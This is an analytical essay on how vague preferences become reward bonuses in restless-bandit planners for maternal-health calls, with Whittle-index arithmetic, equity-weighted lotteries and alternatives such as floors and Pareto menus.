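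The examples didn't help, and they made the result worse when combined with reasoning. An error in the prompt may be the cause. The prompt printed in the paper lists safety fourth and inspecting objects fifth, but in two of the six examples, the reasoning gives safety 0.6 while the answer puts the 0.6 in fifth place. If safety should get the 0.6, copying that answer would reduce the similarity from 1 to 0.375.

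ChatGPT did better when people judged the routes, with the second-highest win rate of the five methods tested. But the win rates all lie between 0.55 and 0.65, and the paper gives neither the number of participants nor a margin of error. The win rates also have little relation to the similarity scores. Groups of five routes produced weights much closer to the experts' than ChatGPT's, but a slightly lower win rate. Either the differences are mostly noise or many sets of weights lead to routes that people find about equally suitable.

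The experiment used the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and a current model would probably be better at working out which objectives matter. It may not be better at deciding how much they matter, because the prompt partly determines that. Its instruction is that the weights "should be spiked", with the most important objective weighted far above the least important. That suits the example of a sleeping child, but for a request for "slightly more" it would push the weights too far apart.

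### The prices that models put on trade-offs

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) inferred one kind of trade-off weight, the price of a discomfort, from models' yes-or-no decisions instead of asking for it directly. Six models, all released in 2024 or early 2025, acted as a user's assistant and accepted or declined offers of money for waiting, walking, going hungry or receiving a painful electric shock. The researchers varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000 and defined the price as the amount at which a model would accept half the time.

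They then reworded the offer to wait an hour for an appointment. The table gives some of the resulting prices in euros.

| Model | Original wording | First person | With reasoning | In French | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 1.19 | under 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 6.14 | over 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.82 | 4.41 | 1.51 | 3.95 | 4.26 |
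| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 2.49 | 3.23 | 7.40 | 4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.93 | 0.55 | 90.32 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 6.74 | 10.50 | 16.34 | 5.94 |

When the prompts were worded identically, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price for the same hour was 55 times Gemini's. Writing the prompt as the user instead of about the user multiplied Gemini's price by six and roughly halved GPT-4o's. Changing the prompt's language had the largest effects. Llama's price hardly moved under the other changes but rose more than a thousandfold in Chinese. Cedro and colleagues did not test any Indian language, but an organisation whose staff write in both Hindi and English would have reason to check whether the price differs between the two.

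Each model was fairly consistent when the wording stayed the same. It usually declined low offers, accepted high ones and switched over a narrow range. Llama's price for an hour was €0.96 with almost no statistical error, but that error covers only repeated runs of one prompt and doesn't measure how the price might change with new wording.

While fixing their software, the researchers found by accident that changing a single space in the prompt switched Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer from accept to reject. This happened at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's answers. It is only one case, and the offer may have been so close to Gemini's switching point that a tiny change in the prompt could reverse the answer. Nobody has measured how common such reversals are.

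The study has no human prices for comparison, so it can't show which model came closest to what users would want. But some decisions are odd even without that comparison. Llama and Gemini would have a user wait up to five hours for about €1, and several models turned down money that required no waiting. Reasoning removed or reduced many of these refusals, but it also lowered every model's price, Mixtral's to a fourteenth of what it had been.

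### What a single number can express

In both Petridis and colleagues' results and Tabach's, degree words that differ clearly in strength mostly led language models to give numbers in the right order, at least where the numbers had room to differ. A health worker who changes "slightly" to "drastically" can therefore expect a larger bonus, but changing "slightly" to "somewhat" may not affect it. Even if the model did distinguish those two words, a search over powers of ten, like the one in the Decision-Language Model, would have no weights close enough together to reflect the difference.

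The size of the number is much less informative, because much of it may come from the person who wrote the prompt. Hwang and colleagues asked for spiked weights, the sample prompt in Behari and colleagues' paper contained the reference weights, and Xiong and Tambe specify a range for the bonus. Such guidance is reasonable, since a model can only guess without information about the scale of the base reward. But if the prompt allows values between 0 and 1, a bonus of 0.3 mostly means "towards the lower end" and doesn't measure how many engaging weeks the health worker would give up.

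A model can give a steady answer without having understood the health worker's request. Haiku's 50% for "slightly" never varied, and GPT-5.4's forced answers for "possible" barely did, although people disagree about that word. Repeating the same prompt measures only how predictable the model is. A more useful check would state the poor mothers' current share of calls, put the request in several wordings and languages, and send it to more than one model. Differences between the resulting bonuses would matter only if they led to different call lists. In that case, the request would be too ambiguous to determine the right list, and someone would have to ask the health worker which one she meant.

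## What a bonus does inside the planner

For a planner that ranks people by Whittle index, a short piece of algebra shows when a larger bonus changes the call list.

### Why a bonus of r raises the index by r

The index comes from looking at one mother on her own. *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World* (2023), a paper on the same kind of maternal-health calls, gives the equations:

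Q(s, no call; λ) = λ + R(s) + γ × (expected value of her next state)

Q(s, call; λ) = R(s) + γ × (expected value of her next state)

As before, λ is the subsidy for leaving her alone, γ is the discount factor, and the index W(s) is the λ at which the two Qs are equal. R(s) is the base reward in her current state, and the value of a state is the larger of its two Qs. A call changes the probability of each next state, so the last terms of the two lines differ.

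Now add a bonus r for every call to her. Each week the planner collects either r for calling or λ for not calling. Subtracting r from both leaves 0 for calling and λ − r for not calling. Since this takes the same amount off every week's reward, whatever the planner does, it can't change which action is best. The problem with the bonus is therefore the old problem with a subsidy of λ − r. The old problem reaches its point of indifference when the subsidy equals W(s), so the new one reaches it when λ − r = W(s), and

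new index = W(s) + r

This holds in every state and for any discount factor, provided the bonus is the same in every state. It also saves computation, because a planner with stored base indices could apply a new bonus by adding r to each of them. In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues find each index by a binary search over subsidies and store the results, because repeating the search is slow.

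The bonus raises the index of each mother in the favoured group by r. Nobody else's index changes, because an arm's index does not depend on the other arms (*Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time*, 2022). The call list changes only if the bonus moves a favoured mother past someone at the cut-off, which is the index of the last person to get a call. Favoured mothers who were already on the list stay on it, and those still below the cut-off don't get a call.

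If the planner always uses all its calls, only the gap between the groups' bonuses matters. Adding 0.02 for low-income mothers and subtracting 0.01 for high-income mothers has the same effect as adding 0.03 for low-income mothers alone.

The bonus also has to depend on whether a call is made. One formula in the main text of *VORTEX* adds it either way. Taken literally, that bonus would have no effect, since the planner would receive it whichever action it chose. The appendix and the prompt in the longer version of the paper both clarify that the bonus is added only for a call.

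### An example with 800 mothers

Xiong and Tambe list the transition probabilities behind their main simulation, so a reader can trace a bonus's effect on the planner by hand. The simulation has 800 mothers, 100 in each of eight types defined by income, education and age. The planner can make 400 calls a week for 50 weeks. For each mother, it receives a reward of 0.8 in a week when she is engaged and 0.2 when she is not.

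Let a be the chance that a disengaged mother is engaged next week without a call, and b the same chance with a call. Let c and e be the corresponding chances for a mother who is already engaged. If the planner cares about the average reward over a long run, the indices are

W(disengaged) = 0.6(b − a) / (1 − c + a)

W(engaged) = 0.6(e − c) / (1 − e + b)

For high-income, highly educated younger mothers, a is 0.10, b is 0.75 and c is 0.40. Being engaged adds 0.6 to the reward this week. It also raises a mother's chance of being engaged next week without a call from 0.10 to 0.40. The total advantage of being engaged, h, therefore satisfies h = 0.6 + 0.30h, so h is about 0.857. A call raises a disengaged mother's chance of engaging by 0.65, so the index is 0.65 × 0.857, or about 0.557.

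The second formula has a different denominator because the index of an engaged mother is lower. At such a low subsidy the planner would call her whenever she dropped out, so her head start is e − b instead of c − a. Both formulas apply when a call helps a disengaged mother at least as much as an engaged one, as it does for all eight types.

The table gives the indices that follow from the paper's probabilities, and the average number of weekly calls each type gets without a bonus.

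| Type of mother | Index when disengaged | Index when engaged | Calls a week, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, high education, older | 0.550 | 0.386 | 43.5 |
| High income, high education, younger | 0.557 | 0.413 | 100.0 |
| High income, low education, older | 0.400 | 0.400 | 66.9 |
| High income, low education, younger | 0.429 | 0.429 | 100.0 |
| Low income, high education, older | 0.413 | 0.353 | 44.4 |
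| Low income, high education, younger | 0.433 | 0.379 | 45.2 |
| Low income, low education, older | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.0 |
| Low income, low education, younger | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.0 |

The planner calls mothers in order of index, starting with the highest. It calls some types only when they are disengaged, and in the long run they are disengaged a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − c + b) of the time. The calls run out among the high-income, less educated older mothers, so the cut-off is their index, 0.400.

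Low-income mothers get 89.6 of the 400 calls, or 22%, and the total reward is about 433 a week. These are long-run averages, and a simulation of 800 people will vary around them. Xiong and Tambe report a share of 22% and a median reward of about 432, which is close enough to suggest that they used the printed probabilities to produce their results.

### Why low-income mothers start with so few calls

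The probabilities imply that a call raises the chance of engaging by exactly as much for a disengaged low-income mother as for a disengaged high-income mother of the same age and education. The low-income mother is more likely to engage after a call, but she is also more likely to engage without one, by the same amount. For income, this differs from Xiong's slides on the method, *Aligning Task Utility and Human Preferences through LLM-Guided Reward Shaping*, which describe high-income, highly educated and young mothers as the easiest to engage.

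A planner that planned only one week ahead would therefore score disengaged mothers in both income groups the same. The gap comes from the later weeks. Engaging a low-income mother this week is worth less in future weeks because low-income mothers drop out again sooner and return without a call twice as often (20% of the time, against 10%). The 22% results from how long the effect of a call lasts, and different probabilities could easily have favoured the other group.

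### How the calls move as the bonus grows

Suppose the planner now receives a bonus for each call to a low-income mother. The next table shows the effect of increasing the gap between the two income groups' bonuses.

| Bonus gap | Low-income share of calls | Mothers engaged in an average week | Loss of total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.021 | 22% | 455 | none |
| 0.021 to 0.047 | 36% | 453 | 0.3% |
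| 0.047 to 0.060 | 39% | 452 | 0.4% |
| 0.060 to 0.079 | 50% | 448 | 1.0% |
| 0.079 to 0.095 | 53% | 446 | 1.2% |
| 0.095 to 0.129 | 75% | 432 | 3.2% |
| 0.129 to 0.250 | 78% | 430 | 3.5% |
| 0.250 to 0.257 | 89% | 411 | 6.0% |
| above 0.257 | 100% | 392 | 8.7% |

The share rises in steps, each at the point where one type of mother overtakes another. Doubling the gap from 0.022 to 0.044 changes nothing, while raising it from 0.094 to 0.096 moves 88 calls a week. The first step comes when engaged low-income, highly educated younger mothers, whose index is 0.379, pass the cut-off of 0.400. The largest comes when less educated younger mothers with low incomes (0.333) overtake those with high incomes (0.429). All 100 mothers in each of these two types have the same index whether or not they are engaged, so almost the whole type changes places at once.

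When a call passes from one mother to another, the planner loses the difference between their pre-bonus indices. The first step moves 55 calls and loses about 0.021 per call, which comes to two fewer engaged mothers in an average week. The step from 53% to 75% moves 88 calls and loses 0.095 per call, or 14 fewer engaged mothers a week.

A bonus gap therefore limits how much base reward the planner will give up to move one call. With a gap of 0.04, the planner makes every move that lowers base reward by less than 0.04. Since an engaged week is worth 0.6 more than a disengaged one, the planner gives up at most one engaged week for every 15 calls it moves. The gap doesn't limit how many calls it moves. A health worker who asks for "slightly more calls" is talking about the number of calls, which the planner can calculate only from the indices of the mothers near the cut-off.

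The last column of the table understates the losses. With no calls, the 800 mothers would still earn about 254 a week, because 156 of them would be engaged anyway and every disengaged mother earns 0.2. The calls add the other 179. The 75% step lowers the reward by 13.6, which is 3.2% of the total but 7.6% of what the calls add.

### Paying for the call or for the result

Behari and colleagues' Decision-Language Model wrote rewards for weeks in which a favoured woman engages, rather than for calls to her. Both index formulas start with 0.6, the value of an engaged week, so if a low-income mother's engaged week is worth k times as much, her index becomes k times as large instead of rising by a fixed amount.

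In the 800-mother example, any k between 1.06 and 1.13 gives low-income mothers 36% of the calls, so a reward of 1.1 for a low-income mother's engaging week and 1 for anyone else's would have a moderate effect. A k between 1.29 and 1.43 gives low-income mothers 75% of the calls, and a k above 1.86 gives them every call. The 21-to-1 ratio in Behari and colleagues' reference rewards would be far more than enough to exclude high-income mothers.

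The two kinds of bonus differ most for people whom a call does not help. If a call has no effect on whether a mother listens, her index is 0, and multiplying it by any k leaves it at 0. A bonus for the call itself raises her index to r, and if r is large enough, she gets a call that would otherwise have gone to someone who would have responded. Rewarding results prevents that waste, but it does little for a group whose members respond weakly, and an organisation may want to reach them for reasons that its listening figures do not include.

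### The same bonus with fewer calls

The steps above assume a budget of 400 calls. With a smaller budget, the cut-off moves up the list and different mothers compete for the last calls. The table compares three budgets for the same 800 mothers. The smallest, 24 calls, is enough for 3% of them, about the proportion that health workers reached in ARMMAN's first field trial.

| Bonus gap | Share with 24 calls | Share with 200 calls | Share with 400 calls |
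|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 23% | 22% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 45% | 22% |
| 0.04 | 0% | 45% | 36% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 56% | 75% |
| 0.13 | 100% | 56% | 78% |

A gap of 0.02 has no effect with 400 calls. With 200 calls, it almost doubles the low-income share, because the cut-off is 0.429 and disengaged low-income, highly educated older mothers are only 0.016 below it. At a gap of 0.10, the larger budget gives the larger share instead.

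With 24 calls, the planner calls only disengaged high-income, highly educated younger mothers, the type with the highest index. Once the gap reaches 0.124, disengaged low-income, highly educated younger mothers have the highest index and receive all 24 calls instead. No fixed bonus would therefore increase calls to this second group only slightly. A programme that doubled or halved its number of health workers could turn a harmless bonus into a drastic one, or the reverse, even if the reward stayed the same.

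### The same bonus with other people and other rewards

The population matters as much as the budget. Xiong and Tambe's second simulation models ranger patrols in a national park with 400 areas of four types and 100 patrols a week. A secure area earns 0.9 and an area at risk earns 0.1. The same formulas give indices of 0.88 and 0.93 for at-risk areas with many animals, and 1.30 and 1.33 for those with few. Without a bonus, the areas with many animals get 46% of the patrols. The bonus gap has to reach 0.42 to raise that share, so the gap of 0.04 that moves 55 calls in the health example would have no effect on the patrols.

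Changing the base reward has a similar effect. Under ARMMAN's own reward, an engaged week is worth 1 more than a disengaged one, compared with 0.6 more under Xiong and Tambe's. With the same 800 mothers and 400 calls, every index and every step in the table would then be two thirds higher. A gap of 0.03 gives low-income mothers 36% of the calls under Xiong and Tambe's reward, but under ARMMAN's it would fall short of the first step, at 0.035, and leave the list unchanged. The degree of priority that a bonus of 0.03 gives therefore depends on the planner it is added to.

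Real populations are more varied than eight types, which makes the steps smaller. An invented example has 400 calls for 400 low-income and 400 high-income mothers, with each group's scores spread evenly over a range of width w. If we ignore changes in state and assume the two ranges overlap around the cut-off, a gap of g raises the low-income scores by g and the cut-off by g/2, because the number of calls stays the same. The low-income share of calls goes up by g/(2w), so a gap of 0.04 adds ten percentage points when w is 0.2 and five when w is 0.4.

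A smooth rise is easier to adjust, since a small change in the bonus causes a small change in the list. But someone still has to look at the spread of the scores to know the size of the effect. A real list also wouldn't be perfectly smooth. ARMMAN's first field trial had 40 clusters and two states, so thousands of women shared at most 80 different scores.

### The unknown bonus behind the 75%

One instruction in Xiong and Tambe's experiments was to "slightly prefer" low-income mothers, whose reported share of calls rose from 22% to 75%. By the arithmetic above, that increase requires a bonus gap between 0.095 and 0.129.

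The prompt in the longer version of the paper asks for much less, telling the language model to keep the bonuses small, for example between −0.02 and +0.02, and to raise the favoured group's coverage towards a target of 50%. If low-income mothers got +0.02 and high-income mothers 0, the gap would fall just short of the first step and nothing would change. The widest gap in the range, 0.04, gives a low-income share of 36%. The prompt also allows bonuses for education and age, but no combination within the suggested range takes the low-income share above 53%. A larger share would require less educated low-income mothers to displace less educated younger mothers with high incomes, and the difference between their indices is too large for these bonuses to overcome.

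The only published bonuses come from a different run, in which the language model had to favour older mothers. It assigned +0.02 to older mothers and −0.01 to younger ones, and older mothers' coverage rose from 47.6% to 53.3%. In the next round, with the same bonuses, coverage was 54.0%. The formulas give 53% with those bonuses, close to the observed figures, but only 39% without them, about nine points below the observed 47.6%. The two rounds with identical bonuses differed by less than one point, so chance alone probably doesn't account for the nine-point gap, which the paper doesn't explain.

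No version of *VORTEX* gives the bonuses that produced the 75%. Xiong and Tambe's 2026 conference version repeats both shares without them, and Xiong's slides don't include them either. The range in the prompt is only a suggestion, and *VORTEX* lets the language model revise its bonuses after each simulated round, so the model may have chosen bonuses well beyond 0.02. The final run may also have used another prompt. A planner that does not rank by these indices could produce 75% from smaller bonuses, though the close match on the starting share and total reward makes that less likely.

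The missing numbers matter because the two likely faults have different remedies. If the language model produced a gap of 0.1, its output fell outside the suggested range, and a hard limit on the bonus would have prevented that. If the output stayed within the range, something in the planner or the simulation turned a small bonus into a large shift, and a limit on the bonus would not have helped.

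## Why the trade-off weight is hard to fix in advance

Xiong and Tambe derive the bonus from a trade-off weight, so a health worker who could name the right weight would not have to guess the bonus. Their approach is called weighted scalarisation, and they look for the policy that maximises

λU − (1 − λ)C

where U is task utility and C is the distance from the wanted coverage. The trade-off weight λ, which has nothing to do with the subsidy λ in the Whittle index, favours task utility when it is near 1 and coverage when it is near 0.

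### Policies that no weight selects

Xiong and Tambe state as a theorem that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises this score for some λ. The "only if" half also requires convexity, which the theorem omits but a later lemma in their appendix assumes. A hypothetical choice between three call lists shows what can go wrong without convexity.

| Call list | Engaging weeks | Percentage points short of the wanted coverage |
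|---|---|---|
| Old list | 1,000 | 20 |
| Compromise | 975 | 10 |
| New list | 960 | 0 |

No list beats another on both measures, so all three are Pareto-optimal. The compromise scores higher than the old list only if λ is below 0.29, because it gives up 25 weeks to get 10 points closer. It scores higher than the new list only if λ is above 0.40, because it gains 15 weeks but loses 10 points. No λ meets both conditions, so the compromise never has the highest weighted score, although a health worker might well prefer it.

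The problem disappears if the programme can choose at random. If it tosses a coin each year to choose between the old list and the new one, on average it gets 980 engaging weeks and falls 10 points short, which is better than the compromise. Mixtures like this make the set of attainable results convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Every policy that is still Pareto-optimal then maximises the score for some λ.

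The coin toss gives a 10-point shortfall only on average, since in any one year the programme is either 20 points short or not short at all. A planner with hundreds of similar mothers can do better by calling only some mothers of a given type each week.

### A weight of 0.5 that changes nothing

Even when some λ leads to the right policy, it may be a number that nobody would think of, because U and C have different units. Xiong and Tambe leave the exact distance measure open. One option they mention is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the delivered shares match the wanted ones and grows as they move apart. With this measure and a target of 50% for each income group, their derivation gives a bonus gap of

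gap = (1 − λ) / (λ × B × T) × ln((1 − D) / D)

where B is the number of calls a week, T the number of weeks and D the low-income share of calls.

In the 800-mother simulation, B is 400, T is 50 and D starts at 22%. The gap must exceed 0.021 to change the call list, which by this formula happens only if λ is below about 0.003. A health worker who chose 0.5, intending to weight the two aims equally, would see no change, and neither would one who chose 0.01. With λ at 0.001, low-income mothers get 36% of the calls, and at 0.0001 they get about 47%.

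The useful values are so small because U totals about 21,600 over the 50 weeks, while C starts at about 0.16. If the programme measured U as a weekly average instead, the threshold would rise from 0.003 to 0.13, even though the mothers and call lists would be the same. Rescaling both measures to run from 0 to 1 would give more natural weights, but the programme would first have to compute the extreme policies to find each measure's range.

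The formula also contains D, the share that the policy delivers, so a fixed λ does not give a fixed bonus. The derivation relies on an approximation around the current policy, and the bonus shrinks as the share approaches its target. Someone therefore has to run the planner, recompute the bonus from the resulting share, and run the planner again. The share also moves in steps, so a small change in λ can have a large effect. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) give this as a reason why covering people's preferences takes a fine grid of weights, with a separately trained model for each.

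Chatbot developers have met a similar difficulty. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes how they often reward a model for several qualities at once and find the weights by trial and error. For example, a developer may know from the start that she wants summaries of under 100 words, but not what weight on brevity will produce them, so she trains the model, checks the lengths and adjusts the weight.

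### The numbers that hospitals chose

Some organisations have nevertheless put a number on priority for disadvantaged people. Health economists use equity weights, which multiply the value of a benefit according to who receives it. With a weight of 1.25, a gain for a disadvantaged person counts as much as a gain 25% larger for anyone else. One way to estimate these weights is to ask the public to choose between a larger total gain and a smaller one that goes to people who are worse off.

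The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a large US hospital group, used weights of this kind to set patients' chances of treatment. In spring 2020 it had too little remdesivir, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, so it held a weighted lottery for 55 courses among 93 eligible patients. White, McCreary and colleagues (2022) report in *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics* that the lottery raised the baseline chance by 25% for patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods and for essential workers, such as bus drivers. It halved the chance for patients likely to die within a year from another condition.

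The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020) explains why certain groups should have priority in its lottery, but not why their chances should increase by 25% instead of 10% or 50%. Guidance from the Pennsylvania Department of Health uses a vaguer phrase for the same idea, "somewhat increased chances". White and colleagues developed the lottery by repeatedly consulting experts in ethics, equity, economics, medicine and hospital operations, and a committee of patients and families endorsed it.

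UPMC could fix its weight of 1.25 in advance because it applies directly to the chance of treatment, an outcome people understand. The 41 patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods had an average chance of 57%, compared with 48% in an unweighted lottery. The same number would have a much larger effect as an equity weight in the 800-mother simulation. Valuing a low-income mother's engaged week at 1.25 times anyone else's would raise the low-income share of calls from 22% to 53%. A lottery increases a person's chances in proportion to their advantage, whereas a planner that ranks people can turn a small advantage near the cut-off into a call every week.

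Simple arithmetic can predict the approximate result of a weighted lottery. In December 2021, UPMC had 450 doses of an antibody drug for 10,834 people with severely weakened immune systems, so it held a lottery and entered people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods twice. They made up 16.6% of the group, so they could expect about 28.5% of the doses. They were allocated 29.1%, according to *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023). Predicting the effect of a reward bonus, however, requires the indices of the people near the cut-off.

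These cases also show how far apart reasonable numbers can be. UPMC gave disadvantaged neighbourhoods a 25% advantage in one lottery and a twofold advantage in the next. *Fair Allocation at COVID-19 Mass Vaccination Sites* proposes allocating vaccine lottery tickets in proportion to the local risk of death, so residents of an area with 10.7 times the risk would get 11 tickets each. The drugs and circumstances differed, which may justify some of the spread. But "priority for disadvantaged neighbourhoods" fits all three numbers, and McCreary and colleagues acknowledge that such systems may rest on criteria that lack consensus. Rame and colleagues object that when engineers fix a trade-off before training, they take on a responsibility that should not be theirs alone, and the result reflects the designers' views.

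A weight that everyone accepts can still go out of date. When evidence emerged that remdesivir worked less well in patients already on a ventilator or a heart-lung machine, UPMC halved those patients' chances of receiving the drug. It also reviewed the baseline chance every week as supply and demand changed.

### Setting a minimum share

Dhillon and colleagues avoid searching for weights by setting a minimum for each desired quality. Their method trains a language model to do its task as well as possible while meeting those minimums. For the health worker, the equivalent would be the policy with the highest task utility among those that give low-income mothers at least, say, 45% of the calls.

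A solver can turn this floor into a bonus. It maximises

U + μ × (calls to low-income mothers − 0.45 × all calls)

and raises μ from 0 until the policy just meets the floor. The number μ is a Lagrange multiplier, the price of a constraint in units of the objective. If the planner always uses all its calls, the second part of the bracket is constant, and the formula simply pays μ for every call to a low-income mother. The multiplier is therefore the bonus gap, and the solver has worked it out from the floor.

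In the 800-mother simulation, a floor of 45% gives a gap of about 0.060. At exactly that gap, engaged low-income, highly educated older mothers tie with engaged high-income, highly educated younger mothers for the last calls. Depending on how the tie is broken, the low-income share can be anything from 39% to 50%, so the bonus alone does not guarantee 45%. The software also has to split the tied calls so that low-income, highly educated older mothers get about 80 calls a week, instead of the 56 or 100 they would get if all the tied calls went to one group. With the floor, about five fewer mothers are engaged in an average week, a loss of 0.7% of total reward.

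Unlike a fixed bonus, a floor adapts when conditions change. If the programme lost half its health workers, the solver would compute a new multiplier for the smaller budget. If low-income mothers already received more than 45% of the calls, the multiplier would be 0 (a property called complementary slackness) and the list would not change, whereas a fixed bonus could still move more calls to them.

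The drawback is that a floor sets the share without limiting what is lost to reach it. A floor of 75% would mean 23 fewer engaged mothers a week in the same simulation. In the simulation of ranger patrols, any rise in the share for areas with many animals would reduce base reward by at least 0.42 for every patrol moved, and a solver told to enforce a higher floor would make those moves automatically. Xiong and Tambe treat the preference as a second objective partly because floors can be impossible to satisfy when they are too strict or conflict with each other.

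The health worker could instead limit the loss in total reward. If she asked for as many calls to low-income mothers as possible within a 1% loss, about 50% of calls would go to them. This may be closer to what people mean when they accept a "marginal" loss, but she would still have to choose the limit.

She would also have to say when the floor applies. Dhillon and colleagues distinguish floors that hold on average, in every case, or with a certain probability. For a call list, these could mean 45% over the year, 45% every week, or 45% in at least nine weeks out of ten. The yearly version would allow a month with hardly any calls to low-income mothers, as long as other months made up for it.

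### Choosing from finished policies

People can also postpone the choice until they have seen the results. For one favoured group this takes little computation, because the planner can add a range of bonuses to its stored indices and simulate each resulting policy. The 800-mother simulation produces only nine distinct policies, apart from those that split ties. A health worker could see that giving low-income mothers 50% of the calls means seven fewer engaged mothers a week and that 75% means 23 fewer, and choose a policy without naming a weight.

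The method takes more computation when each policy is a large neural network. Rame and colleagues reduced the computation by training one copy of a language model for each reward and averaging the copies' parameters. Users can set the proportions of the average after training, so two training runs provide a range of trade-offs between two rewards. On two summarisation datasets, the averaged models performed similarly to models trained separately for each trade-off, slightly worse overall on one dataset and slightly better on the other. Averaging depends on all copies starting from the same pre-trained model.

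A full frontier can overwhelm the people who have to choose from it, because the number of policies grows quickly when there are several favoured groups. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) points out that the frontier also offers no guidance on how to weigh one policy against another. The paper instead computes a small set of policies, called a portfolio, that covers a range of fairness standards, from one that considers only the worst-off group to one that maximises the plain average.

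Their algorithm starts near the worst-off end and finds the best policy for that standard. It then moves along the range for as long as the policy is guaranteed to achieve at least a share α of the best possible score. At the point where the guarantee runs out, it computes a new policy and continues. The number of policies grows at most in proportion to

ln κ / ln(1/α)

where κ is the ratio between the highest and lowest possible rewards. One of their examples is a health programme modelled as a restless bandit, for which they obtain three policies with α set to 0.60. Bar charts show the total reward of each education and age group under each policy, relative to a baseline.

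A portfolio of three policies is small enough to discuss in a meeting, but an α of 0.60 gives a loose guarantee. In the 800-mother simulation, making no calls at all would earn 59% of the highest total reward, so a 60% guarantee would rule out very little for the plain average. The policies may do much better than the guarantee requires. Raising α to 0.95 would tighten the guarantee, but it makes the bound on the number of policies ten times as large.

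Whoever prepares the menu of policies also influences the choice by deciding how many to show, which groups appear in the charts and which fairness standards count. A health worker who cares about mothers without their own phone can't choose well from charts that show only age and education. The charts are also based on estimated transition probabilities, so a policy's trade-offs may be worse in practice than in simulation.

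### Asking for comparisons

A person who finds nine policies too many to compare at once can compare two at a time. Each answer rules out some trade-off weights, and the software can recommend a policy before the exact weight is known. One rule uses regret, which is how much less valuable the chosen policy is than the best one available. The software calculates each policy's largest regret over all the weights that are still possible, and recommends the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

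The next table shows what the rule gives for three policies from the 800-mother simulation if a percentage point of coverage is worth between 0 and 1 engaged mothers a week.

| Low-income share of calls | Mothers engaged | Regret if a point is worth 0 | Regret if a point is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 455 | 0 | 30 |
| 50% | 448 | 7 | 9 |
| 75% | 432 | 23 | 0 |

The largest regret is 30 for the policy with a 22% share, 9 for the one with 50% and 23 for the one with 75%, so the software would recommend the 50% policy before asking any questions.

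Two questions can then confirm or overturn the recommendation. The first is whether the health worker would accept seven fewer engaged mothers a week to raise the share from 22% to 50%. If she would, each percentage point is worth at least 0.25 engaged mothers a week to her. The second is whether she would accept a further 16 fewer to reach 75%. If she would not, a point is worth at most 0.64. For any value in that range, the 50% policy is the best of the three, so its regret is zero and the range needs no further narrowing.

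The rule still depends on the range someone sets at the start. If a point could be worth as much as 2 engaged mothers, the largest regret of the 50% policy would be 34, and the software would initially recommend 75%. The calculation also assumes that every point is worth the same, but a health worker may care much more about getting from 22% to 36% than from 75% to 89%.

People's answers can also mislead the software. The form of the questions matters as well as their number. In Hwang and colleagues' robot experiment, comparing groups of routes worked better than comparing single routes. Comparisons also don't settle disagreements between people. If a health worker would give up 16 engaged mothers to reach 75% and the programme's director would not, their answers lead to different call lists, and the organisation has to decide whose answer to use.

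## Adjusting the bonus through simulation and written feedback

A programme could also leave the search for the right bonus to a language model. In VORTEX, the model proposes a bonus, the planner runs with it in a simulation, and the model receives a written account of the result before proposing another. Xiong and Tambe claim that people can steer a planner this way "without modifying solvers or specifying trade-off weights". The planner's code stays the same because a bonus only changes its input, but it is less clear whether the trade-off weight is gone.

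### One round of the loop

In the health simulation, each round starts by prompting the language model for six numbers, one for each level of income, education and age. A mother's bonus is the sum of the three numbers that apply to her. Software adds the bonuses to the base reward and passes the result to the planner, which computes a policy. The simulation runs this policy once, and the software records its task utility and each group's share of the calls.

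The software then describes in a few sentences how these results differ from those of the previous round. Xiong and Tambe allow either a fixed template or a second query to a language model for this step. The software adds the sentences to the end of the next prompt, below a fixed task description, so the comments accumulate over the rounds. The loop returns the policy from its last round even if an earlier one was better. The Decision-Language Model, by contrast, puts its best previous attempt back into the prompt.

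The preprint, but not the published version, includes an example of the written feedback. Task utility had fallen from 82.4 to 80.7, while coverage had risen from 22.0% to 27.5%. The feedback describes the loss as slight and recommends a larger bonus for patients under 25 and a smaller one for patients over 60, on the grounds that the planner often selects the older patients without any benefit. The example is probably invented. The simulated mothers are only "young" or "old", a maternal health programme has no obvious reason to call patients over 60, and the two recorded measures can't show who benefits from a call.

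Still, the example shows how the wording of the feedback can introduce a weight between utility and coverage. The new policy gained 5.5 percentage points of coverage and lost 1.7 units of utility, or about 0.31 units per point. A health worker who values a point at 0.5 units would welcome the change and might want more of it, while one who values a point at 0.1 units would want to return to the old policy. The feedback recommends going further, which suits only the first worker, and the two measures don't show which worker is using the system.

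### Where the weight went

Xiong and Tambe derive a formula for the bonus that contains λ, "a trade-off weight", but VORTEX never computes the formula. The language model generates the six numbers directly, guided by a prompt that sets a 50% coverage target and suggests a range of −0.02 to +0.02. The prompt also specifies a positive bonus for the favoured group and zero or less for the others.

An engineer chose the target and the range, which together largely determine how strongly the preference counts, as a weight would. The printed prompt has slots for the favoured feature and its level, such as "low income", but none for how much to favour it. Requests for "slightly more" calls and "far more" calls would therefore produce the same prompt. The 50% target also requires a larger increase for some groups than for others. Older mothers start at 47.6% in the printed log and need only a small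 increase, whereas low-income mothers start at 22% and would need more than twice as many calls.

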